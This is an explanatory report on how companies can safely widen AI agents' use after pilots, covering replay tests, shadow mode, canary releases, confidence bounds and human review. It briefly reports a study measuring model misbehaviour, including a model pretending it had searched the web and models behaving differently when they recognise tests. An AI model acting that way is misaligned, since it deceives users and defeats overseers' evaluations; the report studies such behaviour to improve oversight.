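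The figures are also imprecise. Wiblin believes they come from the 52 interviews, in which case 5% is two or three organisations. If three of ten organisations with pilots succeeded, the true success rate could be from 7% to 65%. The researchers describe their figures as "directionally accurate" and say they are based on interviews rather than official company reporting.

The report also contradicts itself. In one place, it states that tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33%. If so, the overall rate would have to be between 33% and 67%, well above both 5% and 25%. Elsewhere, a table gives almost the same percentages as shares of all deployments, which would not show how often either approach succeeds.

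Challapally and colleagues argue that pilots stall mainly because AI tools don't learn from feedback or adapt to a company's work, and they recommend agents with memory. Wiblin notes that all four of them were developing or selling this kind of agent technology. In the group's own survey of obstacles, the most common was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. The concerns about quality give some support to reliability as an explanation, but most of the tools were not agents, and they ran on models from early 2025 or before.

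General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better in the same report. Half of the organisations had piloted one, and 40% had implemented one. Employees could start using these tools without connecting them to company systems, which suggests that ease of adoption matters as well as model quality.

### The cost of too much caution

Keeping a good agent in a pilot also costs money. If the shop's agent really fails on only 0.1% of requests, each month of the pilot costs the shop about $89,000 in missed savings. Customers and patients can lose out too, for example when a patient waits longer for an insurer's approval. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that staff were in short supply, and estimated that their agents took minutes but were still at least ten times faster than people.

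Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits partly limited the agent's autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

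The size of this overhang is uncertain. After mid-January, the longest stretches became slightly shorter. Anthropic compares a figure of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two measure different things. METR's estimate is a time horizon at a 50% success rate, so it doesn't show that the agent could safely run for five hours. OpenAI's agents still failed most half-day research tasks when they worked alone, so benchmarks probably exaggerate how much freedom companies could sensibly give their agents. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the question, because it earns more when customers use its agents more.

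Restrictions that suited one model can prevent a company from benefiting from the next. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that new models broke agents whose instructions and tests they had fitted closely to an older model. They had to keep the old model running alongside the new one. A limit of ten steps also rules out the longer tasks on which agents have improved most.

Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft told Lorica that overly scripted workflows can prevent agents from handling edge cases that developers didn't foresee. Lyft sends sensitive cases, such as those involving fraud or safety, to people, but it doesn't prescribe every step the agent takes. Lorica concludes that companies should limit what an agent is authorised to do, but not necessarily how it works through a problem.

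Suppose the shop's workflow always begins by asking for an order number. A customer who has lost the number gets no further, even if a newer model could find the order from her name and postcode. The shop could instead let the agent choose how to look up records and keep the $50 limit in the refund tool. A better model could then solve more cases without raising the most the shop could lose on any one order.

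## How can a pilot's results justify wider use?

A pilot's success depends on the conditions chosen for it. Suppose a shop lets its refund agent handle 2,000 simple returns, with staff approving every refund, and only ten wrong refunds reach customers. The 0.5% failure rate applies only to the agent and its reviewers working together on simple returns. The agent could do much worse alone or on other requests.

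Reviewers may have corrected most of the agent's mistakes, which would keep them out of the pilot's results. If they changed 90 drafts before approving them, the agent alone could have got up to 100 refunds wrong, or 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because people also change things that aren't mistakes. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that now handles real support sessions. At an earlier stage, staff could reject its suggestions, and about 37% of their rejections were about personal preference or optional steps. If the same share of the 90 changes didn't fix mistakes, the shop's agent would have made about 67 mistakes, or 3.3%.

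The shop can estimate this only if it keeps each draft and the reason for each change. Even then, if a clerk takes over halfway through a conversation, nobody knows how the agent would have finished it. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in self-driving cars. If a safety monitor brakes and there is no accident, that doesn't prove the car needed to brake.

### Replaying past cases

The shop can start by giving the agent a random sample of last year's requests, including kinds that the pilot excluded, and comparing the agent's decisions with the right outcomes. This puts no customer at risk because the shop has already dealt with these requests.

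OpenAI has tested replay as a way to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers later compared these counts with the new model's behaviour in real conversations.

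Replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, though, replay did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

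Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In the same study, a detector labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the information their tools return may have changed since the original run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the tool results recorded in that run. This works until the new model requests something that the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools, and gave it access to the original run, the program code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated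 ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, a simulated tool result can be wrong even if it looks realistic.

A recorded conversation also can't show how the customer would have answered a new question. If the agent asks Mei Davis for her postcode where the clerk asked for her order number, the record doesn't contain her answer.

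### Running the agent alongside people

In shadow mode, the agent works on live requests at the same time as staff, but software blocks its actions so that only the staff's decisions take effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this stage for measuring how often real requests differ from those in earlier tests. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a 90-day plan for smaller companies, says shadow mode can also reveal missing data, unnecessary calls for help and unnoticed corrections by employees. For example, if a shop's clerks routinely fix mistyped order numbers, the agent will fail on those orders and the shop will discover the unwritten step.

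Staff decisions are not always correct. If staff are right on 97% of yes-or-no decisions and the agent on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 8% of them. Someone has to review the disagreements to see who was right, and also a sample of the agreements, since both may be wrong.

Shadow mode doesn't test the consequences of the agent's actions. The customer responds to the clerk rather than the agent, and the software blocks the agent's payments, so they can't time out.

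A short trial may also include few outages or oddly worded requests. The shop can create these by rerunning the pilot's requests with new wording and faulty tools, preferably with faults like those its systems have, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. If the agent fails on 20% of refunds when the payment service times out, and timeouts affect one request in 200, timeouts will add one failure per 1,000 requests. The shop can measure the 20% in the test, but it needs its own records to know how common timeouts are.

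### Releasing the agent to a small random share

In a canary release, the agent acts on a small random share of real requests, such as 1%, and staff handle the rest. Apart from chance differences, that share has the same mix of requests as the rest, unlike a pilot limited to simple returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after shadow mode and advises full release only once the team has tested its monitoring and its way of reversing the change.

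The requests that staff handle also provide a baseline for the agent's results. Borovkov and colleagues compared groups of about 15,000 customers each. Where the agent could act alone, it completed 45% of sessions without staff, and staff spent 39% less time per customer than they did without the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which sessions involved the agent found no significant difference in quality. A comparison of this size can detect common problems, but an average quality score could easily hide a serious error that affects one customer in 10,000.

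A 1% release also can't show what happens at full volume. Waymo's system for confirming its cars' decisions worked during small power cuts but failed during a large one, when too many cars requested confirmation at once.

### How large should the next step be?

Suppose the agent handles 300 random requests without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. That bound still allows about ten failures in the next 1,000 requests, or 100 in the next 10,000. To take on ten times as many requests with the same expected loss, the shop needs to lower the bound to 0.1%, which takes 3,000 random requests without a failure.

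If the shop can accept an average of L failures in the next stage, n clean runs justify a stage of at most

L × n/3 requests

With a limit of ten failures, 300 runs without a failure justify 1,000 more requests. If none of those fail either, the total of 1,300 justifies about 4,300 more.

Most agents will fail sometimes, so the shop should decide in advance how many failures will stop the release. Suppose it can accept a failure rate of 0.1% and plans a stage of 3,000 requests. An agent with that failure rate would fail about three times. If the shop stops the release at the eighth failure, it has about a 1% chance of wrongly stopping that agent and about a 98% chance of stopping one with a failure rate of 0.5%. Severe failures would need a stricter rule, since one deleted database is enough reason to stop.

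A team can stop an agent from acting on its own without abandoning it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if it starts taking more unsupported actions. When one kind of request has a problem, Borovkov and colleagues' system turns off automation for that kind only and goes back to suggesting actions to staff.

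### Building confidence from safe operation

For the most serious failures, the shop needs to know how likely the agent is to get through the next stage without one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much confidence a safe period of operation can support in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their main example is self-driving vehicles, but they say the argument applies to the early use of any system.

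The calculation starts with P, the probability before the pilot that the system has no fault that could cause such a failure. If the system does have such a fault, the calculation assumes the least favourable failure rate, which is low enough that the system has a good chance of passing the pilot but high enough that it is likely to fail in the next stage.

Let x be the chance that a faulty system passes the pilot, and let the next stage be k times as long. After a clean pilot, the chance of a clean next stage is

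(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

The denominator is the chance of passing the pilot, and the numerator is the chance of passing both stages. The lowest result for any x from 0 to 1 is safe to rely on if P is right. If P is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as the pilot, the lowest result is 94%, which occurs when x is about 0.69.

The table applies Bishop and colleagues' figures to a pilot of 3,000 requests without a serious failure.

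| Confidence before the pilot that there is no such fault | Further requests with at least a 95% chance of no serious failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 600 |
| 82% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 9,000 |
| 92% | 15,000 |
| 95% | 300,000 |

With a starting confidence of 82%, the shop can double its total to 6,000 requests, and if those go safely, it can double the total again. It would need a starting confidence of about 95% to justify a stage 100 times as long as the pilot.

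The confidence also covers less time if the agent takes on more work. At 10,000 requests a day, confidence that covers 15,000 requests lasts a day and a half. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles safely for two years, then adds ten a month, and its 95% confidence covers only the next ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year before moving to ten, its confidence always covers at least the next 15 months.

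The hardest part is justifying the starting belief. Bishop and colleagues think a simple safety mechanism in a controlled setting could plausibly have no dangerous faults, but they don't expect this of complex machine-learning systems. They also allow the weaker belief that the failure rate is too low to matter over the next stage, but for complex systems this may hold only for short stages. In the shop's case, 90% confidence is reasonable for the code that blocks oversized refunds, but not for the agent's own decisions.

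The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change and that future cases resemble past ones, so a company can't use a summer of safe driving to predict safety in winter. Because the calculation relies on the chance that the system has no faults, one serious failure eliminates that confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that confidence can grow again after failures if the assessor starts with more detailed beliefs about the possible failure rates.

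### Passing doubtful cases to people

The shop can also widen use by letting the agent handle only the requests it is confident about. Suppose the agent would get 500 of 10,000 requests wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 requests it is least confident about, passing those requests to staff leaves 200 errors in the other 9,000, an error rate of 2.2%. The benefit depends on how many of the agent's errors are among its low-confidence requests.

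| Share of all errors in the least confident 10% of cases | Error rate on the remaining cases |
|---|---|
| 10% (confidence reveals nothing) | 5.0% |
| 30% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

Some capable agents are close to the top row. The most accurate agent on the Princeton tracker was barely better than chance at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A separate program may be better at judging an agent's output. Borovkov and colleagues trained one on staff's decisions to accept or reject an agent's suggestions, and it identified acceptable actions slightly more accurately than the model's own confidence did.

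Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much this can matter. They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney damage after a scan. If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of them right, and people get a share h of the rest right, the overall success rate is

c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers chose each agent's confidence threshold on one set of cases and tested it on another, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it. A firm comparing only accuracy without human review would see almost no difference between GPT-5.4, at 72.8%, and Sonnet 5, at 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39% of its cases, compared with 30% for Sonnet 5.

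These figures assume a value for h, the reviewers' success rate, which the researchers did not measure. If the shop's staff correct 80% of the 300 errors passed to them, 60 remain. Adding the 200 errors in the cases the agent kept brings the overall error rate to 2.6%. The shop also needs to check a random sample of the confident cases, or it may never find out about those 200 errors.

### How well do people check?

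People often miss mistakes in an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies that varied how an agent's steps were shown to the people checking them. Participants who saw a detailed list of steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

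Asking people to check more cases can lead them to catch fewer errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five approval requests with one who gets hundreds, and argues that the second may approve a harmful action out of habit. Suppose an agent makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, 300 of them in the 1,000 cases where it is least confident. If staff check only those 1,000 and catch 90% of the errors in them, they find 270. If they check all 10,000 but catch only 50%, they find 250 after checking ten times as many cases.

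People are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A shop could have staff decide some refunds before they see the agent's answer, though this takes longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may also gradually lose the skills they need to check the work, and that review can become ineffective long before a failure reveals it.

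*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the evidence on human oversight comes from artificial tasks, so a firm can't assume its staff will catch errors at the rate a study reports. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing too. The shop could test its reviewers by adding refunds with known errors to the review queue, as long as its software blocks their payment. If staff catch 32 of 40, their true detection rate is probably between 64% and 91%.

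### When the evidence expires

A pilot's results apply to a particular agent doing particular work, and can become out of date if either changes. Even then, the shop doesn't always have to repeat the whole pilot.

| What has changed | What the shop can still use | What it should test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Past requests, and tests of the ordinary code around the agent | Replay, then a small random release |
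| A tool | Results on requests that don't use the tool | Requests that use it, including with faults |
| The users | Results on requests that both groups make in similar ways | Shadow mode with the new users |
| The task mix | The success rate for each kind of request | Kinds of request that are new or had little data |

It is harder to adjust a pilot's results for a new model than for a new mix of tasks, because the new model may fail on requests that the old one handled well.

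Evidence from old conditions can give some support for use in new ones if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer dangerous situations. After 200 failure-free tests in the new setting, the assessor's confidence in the vehicle is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free tests from the old setting raises it to about 90%. Further tests from the old setting add little, because they can't remove the doubt about whether the two settings are alike.

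Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions and other settings then, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from changes in what users asked. Whatever the cause, a shop should keep checking a random sample of its agent's work after the pilot ends.

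### What success rate should an agent have to reach?

Official work on standards for agents is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols so that people can use agents securely and with confidence.

Older industries differ in how they use numerical targets. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed good practice, without asking for statistical proof that the software meets their one-in-a-billion target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing.

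Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set their own minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot. They also warn that a good score alone is not enough reason to deploy an agent.

A shop can work out a minimum success rate from its costs. If the agent saves 50 cents per request and a wrong refund costs $200, the agent has to succeed at least 99.75% of the time for the shop to break even. To show this with 95% confidence, the agent has to handle a random sample of about 1,200 requests without a failure. If the refund tool limits the loss to $50, the agent needs to succeed only 99% of the time, and a sample of about 300 requests is enough.
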